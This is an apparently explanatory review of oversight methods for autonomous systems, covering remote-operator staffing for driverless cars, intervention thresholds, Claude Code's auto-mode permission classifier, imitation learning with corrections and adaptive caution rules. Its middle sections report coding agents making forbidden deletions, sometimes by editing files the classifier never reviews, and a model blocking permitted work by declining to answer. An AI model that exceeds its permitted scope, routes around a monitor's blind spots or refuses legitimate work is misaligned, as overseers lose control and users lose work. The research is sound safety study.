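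In the paper's model, cooperation between cars eased the demand on operators more effectively than hiring did. A driverless car on the motorway could slow down to make room for a joining car and hold back the traffic behind it. With 30% of vehicles driverless, one team covered 99.9999% of risky merges if the cars cooperated and just over 90% if they did not. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* puts the team at one operator for every 47 driverless cars.

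That ratio covers only merges, which take up a small part of a journey, and relies on simplified traffic. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) instead simulated traffic at 1,097 merging points, using road-sensor data from three California counties on one Wednesday in 2018. The table shows how many operators would be needed if a quarter of vehicles were driverless and did not communicate with each other.

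| County | Average number needed | Highest number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 7.2 | 24 |
| San Bernardino | 5.7 | 22 |
| Los Angeles | 8.1 | 32 |

The peaks were three to four times the averages, and Los Angeles had a sudden peak in the afternoon. Even so, 32 operators is far fewer than the 5,067 that Los Angeles would have needed at its busiest moment with one operator per driverless car.

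Hickert and colleagues also found that one team for all three counties could be smaller than three separate teams together, and that the saving grew as they required higher reliability. By the formula above, three regions that each keep an average of 10 operators busy would need 29 operators each, or 87 in total, to leave fewer than one request in a million unanswered. A single team covering all three would need 59, because the regions are unlikely to peak at the same moment. A blackout or storm that affected all three would remove much of that advantage.

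Even small clusters of requests increase the number of staff needed. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies its analysis to the remote operators of a driverless taxi fleet. If an average of 10 operators are busy and requests arrive singly, the number busy has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the same requests arrive in groups of five, the standard deviation rises to about 5.5. The team then needs a roughly 70% larger margin of staff above the average, although the total work is the same.

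Real operators need more slack than these models allow. Hickert and colleagues left out breaks and the time people need between tasks, and they assumed an operator would always be ready within five seconds. They cite a report that Cruise, a driverless taxi company, answered 98% of its cars' requests in San Francisco within three seconds, which suggests quick answers are possible. But Cruise's cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, so its operators had frequent practice.

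A team large enough for the peaks has little to do for much of the day. In the Los Angeles simulation, only about a quarter of the 32 operators would be busy on average. Answering immediately requires this spare capacity, but it brings back the problem of keeping people ready for rare requests. A company can give idle operators work that they can drop at once, or rotate them so that each person gets a steady flow of requests while on duty and the rest stay on call. Either arrangement needs testing with real people, because the queueing formulas cover only whether an operator is free and don't model whether that operator makes the right decision.

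## Getting the same reliability from fewer interventions

If a threshold produces more interventions than an operator can staff, the operator can raise it, but more failures then get through. This only moves the operating point along the frontier. A change improves the frontier if it gives higher reliability at the same intervention rate or, equivalently, the same reliability with fewer interventions.

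In the worked example with the threshold at 1, the supervisor intervenes 227 times and 973 tasks succeed. The table shows how many interventions would be needed for 973 successes after a single improvement, if the operator also reset the threshold.

| Improvement | Interventions per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 227 |
| The fallback saves every failing task it receives, instead of 90% | 155 |
| The average scores of failing and succeeding tasks are 3 standard deviations apart, instead of 2 | 97 |
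| The acting system would fail at 50 tasks, instead of 100 | 50 |

A better acting system reduces interventions much only if the threshold is reset. If the threshold stayed at 1, successes would rise to 985 but interventions would fall only to 193, because most of them are false alarms.

The test counts all interventions equally, so it does not detect changes that reduce the human time each one takes. An operator short of staff should measure minutes of human time instead of the number of interventions.

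### How auto mode decides what to review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, but it lets some actions go ahead without review. These include actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user has specifically allowed, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, because honoring them would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

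The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also skip the classifier, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast, deliberately cautious filter first gives a one-word answer, and any command it allows runs. If it flags a command, the same language model rereads the material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most commands never reach this slower second stage, which can reuse most of the first stage's computation. Anthropic tested the filter alone and both stages together.

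| | Ordinary commands blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous commands allowed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

### Better judgement or less caution

The reasoning stage reviews only the commands that the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch a dangerous command that the filter missed, and any dangerous command it releases adds to the misses. It releases about 95% of the filter's false alarms but only 11% of its correct alarms. With both stages, 83% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of ordinary ones are blocked. If the reasoning stage had released flagged commands at random until the same 0.4% of ordinary ones remained blocked, only 4% of dangerous ones would have been blocked.

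Anthropic could also have reduced false alarms by making the filter less cautious. It did not publish the filter's results at other settings, but we can roughly estimate them from the worked example's bell curves. If those curves fit the filter, lowering its false-alarm rate to 0.4% would raise its misses to about 41%. With reasoning, misses at that false-alarm rate were 17%, so by this estimate reasoning improved the frontier. Misses still rose from 6.6% to 17% because Anthropic used the improvement to reduce false alarms and gave up some of the filter's caution to reduce them further.

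The estimate depends on the assumed curves and a small number of cases. If 9 of the 52 dangerous commands got through, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. The 1,000 artificial data leaks give a firmer result in the same direction. A less cautious filter missed an estimated 21% of them, and the two stages together missed an estimated 5.7%.

Whether auto mode is now cautious enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the reasoning stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous command it lets through. If each false alarm takes ten seconds to handle, that saves a little over two hours. That is a bad trade for commands whose damage would take longer to repair, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

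### Why a block costs less than a stop

The agent can try another way after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. If every false alarm ended the session, about a third of sessions with 100 reviewed commands would end that way. In the cost rule, allowing retries keeps both the cost of an intervention and the harm rate small, so the same budget allows a more cautious supervisor.

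Retrying does not help if the agent keeps proposing the same kind of action, so Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. If false alarms were independent, the chance of the classifier blocking three ordinary commands in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row more likely mean that the agent is pursuing something it should not, or that the classifier lacks a fact, such as who owns a storage folder, and a person can resolve either problem.

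A count of blocks does not show how many were necessary. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate work. But a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce the same figure if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed commands and none was dangerous.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

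*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the exact target or its limits unclear. The tasks were cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change.

The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what was allowed. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes, or 20%. A language model labelled the changes, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

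Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from changes that the classifier never reviewed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Version control offers little protection when a file is a live record that other systems act on. It is unknown how often real projects keep such records in the project folder.

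The classifier also failed to distinguish forbidden from permitted changes among those it did review. It blocked 27 of 91 forbidden changes (30%) and 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%). On requests that involved production systems, auto mode blocked more forbidden changes (25% instead of 12%) but also more permitted ones (35% instead of 9%), which is consistent with moving along a frontier.

The remaining difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 dangerous commands came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so somebody had recognised the danger. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, sometimes with names that differed by one letter. Both miss rates are valid, but a user who gives vague instructions about shared systems should expect a rate closer to the one Ji and colleagues found.

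Auto mode barely changed how the tasks ended. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% without any review, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

### Telling the supervisor what is allowed

A supervisor cannot enforce a rule it has never been given. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and with two other programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of 143 forbidden actions the agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old files for a range of tickets omitted the rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

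The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted owner, environment and part of the project. They gave each supervisor the same recorded actions with and without the sentence, so differences in the agents' behaviour could not affect the comparison.

| Supervisor | Misses without the sentence | Misses with it | False alarms without the sentence | False alarms with it |
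|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three supervisors, which a change of threshold could not have achieved. (The drop in Codex's false alarms narrowly missed statistical significance.)

Switching to a stronger model did not have this effect. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any request that reached its second stage, and the software treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 permitted actions from other tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

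More information about the target helped only once the rule was clear. Yang and colleagues also ran a common checking procedure with nine models. With the original requests, showing the models the output of earlier commands left misses at about 60%. With the added sentence, showing the output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the supervisor needs the earlier output to identify the job's owner and the rule to establish that ownership matters.

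Auto mode's classifier does not read command outputs or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to steer the classifier toward a bad decision, and found that including both outputs and explanations made it worse at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier selected facts, such as whether a repository is public when the agent is about to send code to it. Users can also supply facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode initially trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies, and it blocks uploads to a company's other storage until someone lists that storage as trusted.

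The added sentence also improved the acting agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the answer key. Real users may forget a restriction or state it wrongly, and the researchers did not test incomplete rules. If the agent has to ask for the rule, that question also counts as an intervention, though one question at the start may replace several later.

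### Trying an action before approving it

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. A command that cleans up a software project may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on instructions stored there. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a supervisor called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to keep its results:

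1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to connect to the network.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise, the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

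Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so a supervisor that judged only the request and command could not tell the two apart. They also varied what the approving model could see.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
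|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but with predicted effects the model still blocked most of the harmless tasks. It rarely blocked a task just because of uncertainty when it observed the effects.

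When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of harmless twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. They had designed these tasks around damage that a command's text does not reveal, which favours Caper. On 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, the same replacement reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both supervisors used an OpenAI model in these comparisons, so the figures do not measure the classifier that Anthropic runs.

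The timing of the review also matters. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. It completed 22.5% of the tasks safely with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% with Caper, which undoes only the blocked command and explains why.

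Caper adds about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of the few seconds the approving model takes. It cannot undo an email or a payment, so it has to keep such effects inside the isolated workspace, but some useful commands need a network connection. A program may also behave differently when it runs again.

An operator can also accept a higher threshold when failures can be reversed. In the earlier example, a failure destroyed records worth $10,000, and the supervisor had to interrupt 938 of 1,000 tasks. If a saved copy let the operator restore the records for $100, the supervisor would intervene at a failure probability of 3.8% instead of 0.08% and interrupt about 375 tasks.

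Limiting the agent's permissions has a similar effect. An agent that cannot reach the customer database cannot damage it, so protecting the database doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's commands. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, cuts permission prompts by 84%. However, someone has to set up and maintain the restrictions, which includes configuring each new capability.

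### Turning corrections into training data

When a person takes over from a robot, the robot can learn to handle the same situation from a record of what they did. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how robots learn from experience, explains why these corrections are useful. A robot that only copies recorded demonstrations learns what to do in the situations they contain, but a small error can take it into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error. In DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert shows the robot what to do in the situations that the robot itself reaches. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when necessary.

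More practice without corrections helps less. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that adding data from a robot's own attempts often brings modest gains that level off and can reverse.

Corrections take a lot of an expert's time if the expert has to watch constantly, so researchers have developed supervisors that automatically trigger requests for corrections. ThriftyDAgger, which sets its thresholds from a target rate of requests, is a common baseline for newer methods.

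### AIM

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that a robot's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it needs help. A robot may be sure of a wrong action, or unsure in a situation it handles well. Their method, AIM, trains the alarm score on the difference between the robot's actions and the expert's.

The expert first watches two runs and corrects the robot. In the situations where the expert acted, AIM trains the score towards −1 for the expert's action, and towards +1 for the robot's action if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. Further training passes high scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake. The robot asks when its score is above a threshold, which is the score that 5% of the situations in its own record exceed. The robot regains control when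 its proposed action is close enough to the expert's. As the robot learns to act like the expert, its scores fall.

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator with heavy traffic and in a simple grid of rooms where the robot had to open doors to reach a goal. They limited each method to 2,000 steps of expert effort. Watching counted as effort, so methods with constant supervision used one of these steps for every step the robot took. The table shows how often the trained robot then succeeded without help.

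| Method | Expert steps, driving | Success, driving | Expert steps, rooms | Success, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger (expert watches) | 2,000 | 61% | 2,000 | 20% |
| PVP (expert watches) | 2,000 | 62% | 2,000 | 34% |
| Ensemble-DAgger (asks when uncertain) | 2,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |
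| The expert | – | 84% | – | 78% |

In the driving task, the expert was in control for 24% of steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. AIM did not ask for help less often, but the robot learned more from about the same number of expert steps. In the rooms, AIM succeeded more often with a fifth of the expert effort.

The expert in both tests was a trained program that answered immediately and consistently. A person would take time to understand each situation, and inconsistent corrections would make AIM's score less accurate. Cai and colleagues also reported the best version of the robot from each of five training runs, which makes all the success rates somewhat optimistic.

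### Reward-DAgger

AIM has to retrain its score as the robot learns. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by monitoring progress on the task instead of the robot's decisions. A general-purpose model uses camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The supervisor calls a person if estimated progress falls steadily by at least 0.05 within the last 75 steps, as when the robot drops an object. It also calls a person if estimated progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot repeatedly misses a grasp. The person finishes the attempt, and the robot trains on the corrections.

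Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks and used them unchanged on four tasks with a real robot arm. They compared the method with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which triggers a request for help when the robot's control policy is uncertain about its proposed action. The table shows success without help, in 20 attempts at each task, after two rounds of corrections.

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
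|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Remove a towel and a screwdriver from a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Over all four tasks, the robot succeeded in 39 of 80 attempts before the corrections. Afterwards, it succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger. With so few attempts, chance could explain Reward-DAgger's lead. In simulation, where another robot policy acted as the expert, Reward-DAgger improved the robot on all four tasks and had the highest final success rate on two.

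To account for the expert's help, the researchers divided the combined success rate of robot and expert by 1 plus the share of attempts in which the expert took over. After two rounds with the real robot, this "return on human effort" averaged 0.66 for Reward-DAgger, 0.60 for Diff-DAgger and 0.51 for ThriftyDAgger. The measure penalizes interventions heavily. At a value of 0.66, one more intervention raises the score only if it adds more than 0.66 of a success, while the worked example mostly set this threshold at 0.05. The real-robot figures also don't count actual rescues, because a person judged whether an expert could have saved each attempt when the alarm sounded.

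Reward-DAgger responds only after progress has fallen or stalled. This delay is acceptable for a missed grasp, but not for a movement that could break something. Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts failures before the robot acts.

### When caution hides what the system can do

A cautious supervisor collects more corrections, but the acting system learns something it needs from a smaller share of them. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 nearly doubles the number of failing tasks caught, but takes almost eight times as many interventions. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with their real robot, where ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often interrupted successful attempts, particularly in the early rounds.

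Frequent interruptions also make the acting system look less capable than it is. At a threshold of 0, it finishes only half as many tasks alone as it could. An operator who judged it by that number would conclude that it needed close supervision and might keep the threshold low. If the person finishes every interrupted attempt, as in Reward-DAgger, the robot also gets no practice at the later steps of those attempts.

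The operator can learn more by letting the system continue where a failure would do little damage, such as in simulation or on tasks that are easy to repeat. With saved copies to restore, the operator can also do this for some riskier actions. Caper, for example, lets even a suspicious command run, so the operator sees what it does and can still undo it.

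## Resetting the threshold when the system or its work changes

A threshold that suits one version of an acting system can be wrong for the next, even if the supervisor works exactly as before. Suppose an update to the acting system in the worked example cuts the number of failing tasks from 100 in 1,000 to 10. The base rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the two bell curves of alarm scores stay the same. With the threshold still at 1, the supervisor produces these results per 1,000 tasks:

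| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tasks caught | 84 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 143 | 157 |
| Interventions | 227 | 165 |
| Share of interventions that are correct alarms | 37% | 5% |

Because the acting system has improved, only one in 20 of the supervisor's alarms now points to a real problem, down from more than one in three. The supervisor still ranks tasks as well as before, but the people who answer its alarms could easily conclude that it has become worse.

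After the update, the cost rule raises the best threshold from 0.85 to 2.05. With *c*/*V* at 0.05, the supervisor should still intervene when the failure probability exceeds 7.6%, but a score of 0.85 now corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.85, the supervisor intervenes 204 times per 1,000 tasks and 994.0 tasks succeed. At 2.05, it intervenes 25 times and 993.9 succeed. The old setting is worse than having no supervisor, because it adds 4 successes to the 990 the acting system achieves alone, while its interventions cost as much as 10 successes are worth.

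How the threshold should move depends on how the operator chose it.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold at a base rate of 10% | Threshold at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, with *c*/*V* at 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.05 |
| Budget of 100 interventions per 1,000 tasks | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| At most 5% of failing tasks missed | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| At most 5% of succeeding tasks interrupted | 1.64 | 1.64 |

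When the acting system improves, a fixed budget moves the threshold in the opposite direction from the cost rule. Fewer tasks fail, so more of the budget goes to false alarms. An operator who works to a budget should therefore reduce it.

The supervisor is also harder to check after the update because failures are rarer. Estimating its catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 failing tasks, which means running 10,000 tasks when 1% fail, compared with 1,000 when 10% fail. The remaining failures may look different from those the update removed. If their average score were 1 instead of 2, a threshold of 2.05 would catch only 15% of them instead of 48%. Few operators would notice the change, because the intervention rate would fall only from about 25 to 21 per 1,000 tasks.

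### When the work changes

The threshold can also go out of date when the tasks change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes software that warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software raised alerts for 9% of patients a day in the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, and for 21% three weeks after them. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so staff had more to answer even though the number of patients had fallen by 35%. It is unclear from the counts how many of the extra alerts were false, since COVID-19 can itself make patients dangerously ill.

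Silencing repeated alerts can remove useful ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled a common hospital practice of muting alerts for a time. Muting reduced the model's AUROC to 0.53, almost no better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm earlier, and the muting then hid the alerts closer to when they needed treatment.

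### How successful interventions distort the data

Recalibrating on recent outcomes can make the supervisor worse, because interventions change those outcomes. In the original worked example, 37% of the tasks above a threshold of 1 would fail if left alone. The fallback prevents most of these failures, so only 5% of the tasks fail. An operator who fitted new probabilities to the recorded outcomes would conclude that high scores carry little risk and raise the threshold, which would let through failures the fallback had been preventing.

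*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in medicine. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks like an overestimate, so the model appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective.

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads people to withhold help. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that refuses a form of life support to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Patients with a predicted 9% chance go without it and die, so the retrained model predicts 0% for patients like them. A supervisor that stops tasks it predicts will fail can confirm its own predictions in the same way.

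Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials, or models that predict the outcome under each treatment. Randomising interventions for tasks close to the threshold, as described earlier, serves the same purpose for a supervisor. Such trials are slow, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a rule that changes a system's caution continually without estimating any failure probabilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write it in a form where higher values mean more caution:

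new caution = old caution + *η* × (loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the average loss the operator will accept, and *η* is the step size. A loss of 1 means the task failed, whether or not the supervisor intervened, so the operator can apply the rule without knowing what would have happened if the supervisor had acted differently.

Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.1, and caution is 1 minus the threshold. Each failure adds 0.095 to caution, and each success subtracts 0.005.

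| Task | Outcome | Caution afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Fails | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 2 | Succeeds | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 3 | Succeeds | 0.085 | 0.915 |
| 4 | Fails | 0.180 | 0.820 |

It takes 19 successes to cancel one failure, so caution stays level when one task in 20 fails, which is the 5% target.

The guarantee comes from adding up the steps. After *n* tasks, the total change in caution is *η* times the total loss minus *η* times *n* times the target. Rearranging gives

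average loss = target + (final caution − starting caution)/(*ηn*)

If some level of caution prevents all losses, caution can only fall once it reaches that level, so it can never exceed it by more than one step. The average loss is therefore at most

target + [(safe caution − starting caution)/*η* + 1]/*n*

If a threshold of −1 prevented every loss in this example, safe caution would be 2 and the extra term would be 21/*n*. The limit would be 26% after 100 tasks, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. A step size of 1 would reduce the limit after 100 tasks to 8%, but each failure would then lower the threshold by 0.95.

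### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds even if the tasks change without warning or an opponent chooses them, because it makes no assumption about which tasks arrive. However, it requires a sufficiently safe fallback. Lekeufack and colleagues call a system "eventually safe" if some level of caution brings its average loss to or below the target within a fixed number of steps. The definition allows for systems that can't become safe immediately, such as a moving robot that may need several steps to stop.

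The fallback in the worked example is not safe enough to meet every target. At a base rate of 10%, no threshold brings the failure rate below 2.1%. If the operator set a target of 2%, caution would keep rising until the supervisor intervened in every task, and 2.8% of tasks would still fail.

The operator must also see the losses. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to *D* steps in seeing them adds at most *D*/*n* to the limit, and that random errors in the recorded losses matter less as tasks accumulate. A consistent error continues to matter however many tasks are run. If the operator notices only half of all failures, for example, the rule can hold the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

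Outcomes that are checked only occasionally can still guide the rule if the operator knows the chance of each check. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) divide each adjustment to caution by that chance. If the chance is 10%, a checked failure raises caution by 0.95 instead of 0.095, to make up for the failures nobody checked. They tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to wipe along a straight line. When the person switched to a zigzag, the robot became less certain and asked for help more often, so it learned the new movement faster than it did with an earlier method.

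A threshold can meet a poorly chosen target. In the worked example at a base rate of 10%, a 5% target would move the threshold to about 1.85, where 950 tasks succeed. With *c*/*V* at 0.05, the cost rule would choose a threshold where 975 succeed.

If the base rate then fell to 1%, every failure rate the supervisor could produce would be below the target, and caution would fall by an average of 0.004 per task for as long as that lasted. After 1,000 tasks, it would take about 42 failures in a row to restore the earlier threshold. The operator should therefore set a minimum level of caution. A minimum does not weaken the guarantee, because it can only make the system more cautious.

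Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that the average can also hide poor results if it counts stopped tasks as having no loss. If a supervisor stops half of all tasks and 10% of the rest fail, the average loss is only 5%. Kotte tested online adjustment on language models that extract information or answer questions. It helped when the data changed gradually, but when the models moved to a different dataset, the error rate among released answers exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. The adjustment rule printed in the paper releases more answers after an error, which may be a misprint, so this result is weak evidence against online adjustment in general.

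### Why an average does not suit rare disasters

An average can stay within its limit while individual steps are dangerous. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from recorded video. A rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. With the smallest of four step sizes, the robot reacted too slowly and hit someone. With the other three, it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, but its closest approach to a pedestrian was 1.1 to 1.3 metres. A robot that ignored people crossed in under 9 seconds and hit someone, while one with a fixed, very cautious setting never got across.

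The rule adjusts too late to prevent rare disasters. If an operator can accept one disaster in 100,000 tasks, the rule gradually lowers caution until the first disaster happens, and only then raises it noticeably. The extra allowance, given by the 21/*n* term above, would take 2.1 million tasks to shrink to the size of the target. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions.

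### Tests on MACHIAVELLI

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action would be. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, respect for others' choices, fairness and trust. For each action, the software added up how far its five ratings differed from those of the least harmful action and multiplied the total by the current caution. It subtracted this penalty from the action's usefulness rating, then chose the action with the highest result.

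The loss counted ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful action. The researchers played two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, ten times each for 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero* | Reward, *Hero* | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward, *Pendragon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
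| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

The violation rate fell as the target became stricter and never exceeded it by more than 1.2 percentage points. Overman and Bayati attribute the slight excess in *Hero* at the 5% target to the run being short. The 15% target did not measurably reduce reward in *Hero*, but it reduced reward in *Pendragon* by about a fifth.

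A language model identified the violations, and its judgements determined both the least harmful action and the loss. The test therefore shows that the rule can control a loss observed at every step, but not how the rule would perform if the model missed violations.

Overman and Bayati also compared adjustable and fixed caution in a simulated landscape where an agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both methods caused harm in about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. In sample journeys of 70 steps, adjustable caution harmed fewer animals in summer (61 instead of 88) but more in winter (55 instead of 19). The adjustable rule had relaxed when the danger fell in winter, which a target for the average allows.

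### Watching for changes while the threshold adjusts

Online adjustment can hide a change the operator needs to know about. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that shortlists answers to ten-option questions. When the questions changed, the correct answer was missing from 48.6% of shortlists with a fixed threshold, but from only 10.7% with online adjustment, close to the 10% target. The adjusted shortlists also stayed almost the same length, at nearly nine options. Neither their miss rate nor their length would have alerted an operator to the change, so the operator also needs a separate test for it.

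### When failures cluster

A recent failure may be a reason for more caution. An AI agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then draw another wrong conclusion from the edit. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

rate now = baseline rate + Σ *a* × e^(−time since incident/*τ*)

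The sum runs over past incidents, *a* is the initial increase in the rate after each one, and *τ* sets how fast that increase fades. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 incidents an hour, *a* is 1 an hour and *τ* is half an hour. Just after an isolated incident, the rate is 1.2 an hour, six times the baseline. An hour later, it is 0.34. Each incident leads directly to an average of 0.5 more, so the long-run rate is 0.4 an hour, twice the baseline.

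Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones by fitting models with and without incident history. In one dataset of 163 sessions by programming agents, they tested the models on 78 sessions, which contained 52 errors. Including the history improved predictions of when errors occurred. The log-likelihood gain was 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the observed timing about 21% more likely per error.

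The second dataset covered 950 runs of office-style and technical tasks and recorded failures such as badly formed commands. At least one failure occurred in 159 runs, and 53 of those had failures at more than one decision. History again improved predictions on held-out runs, after allowing for the model, the task and how far the run had progressed.

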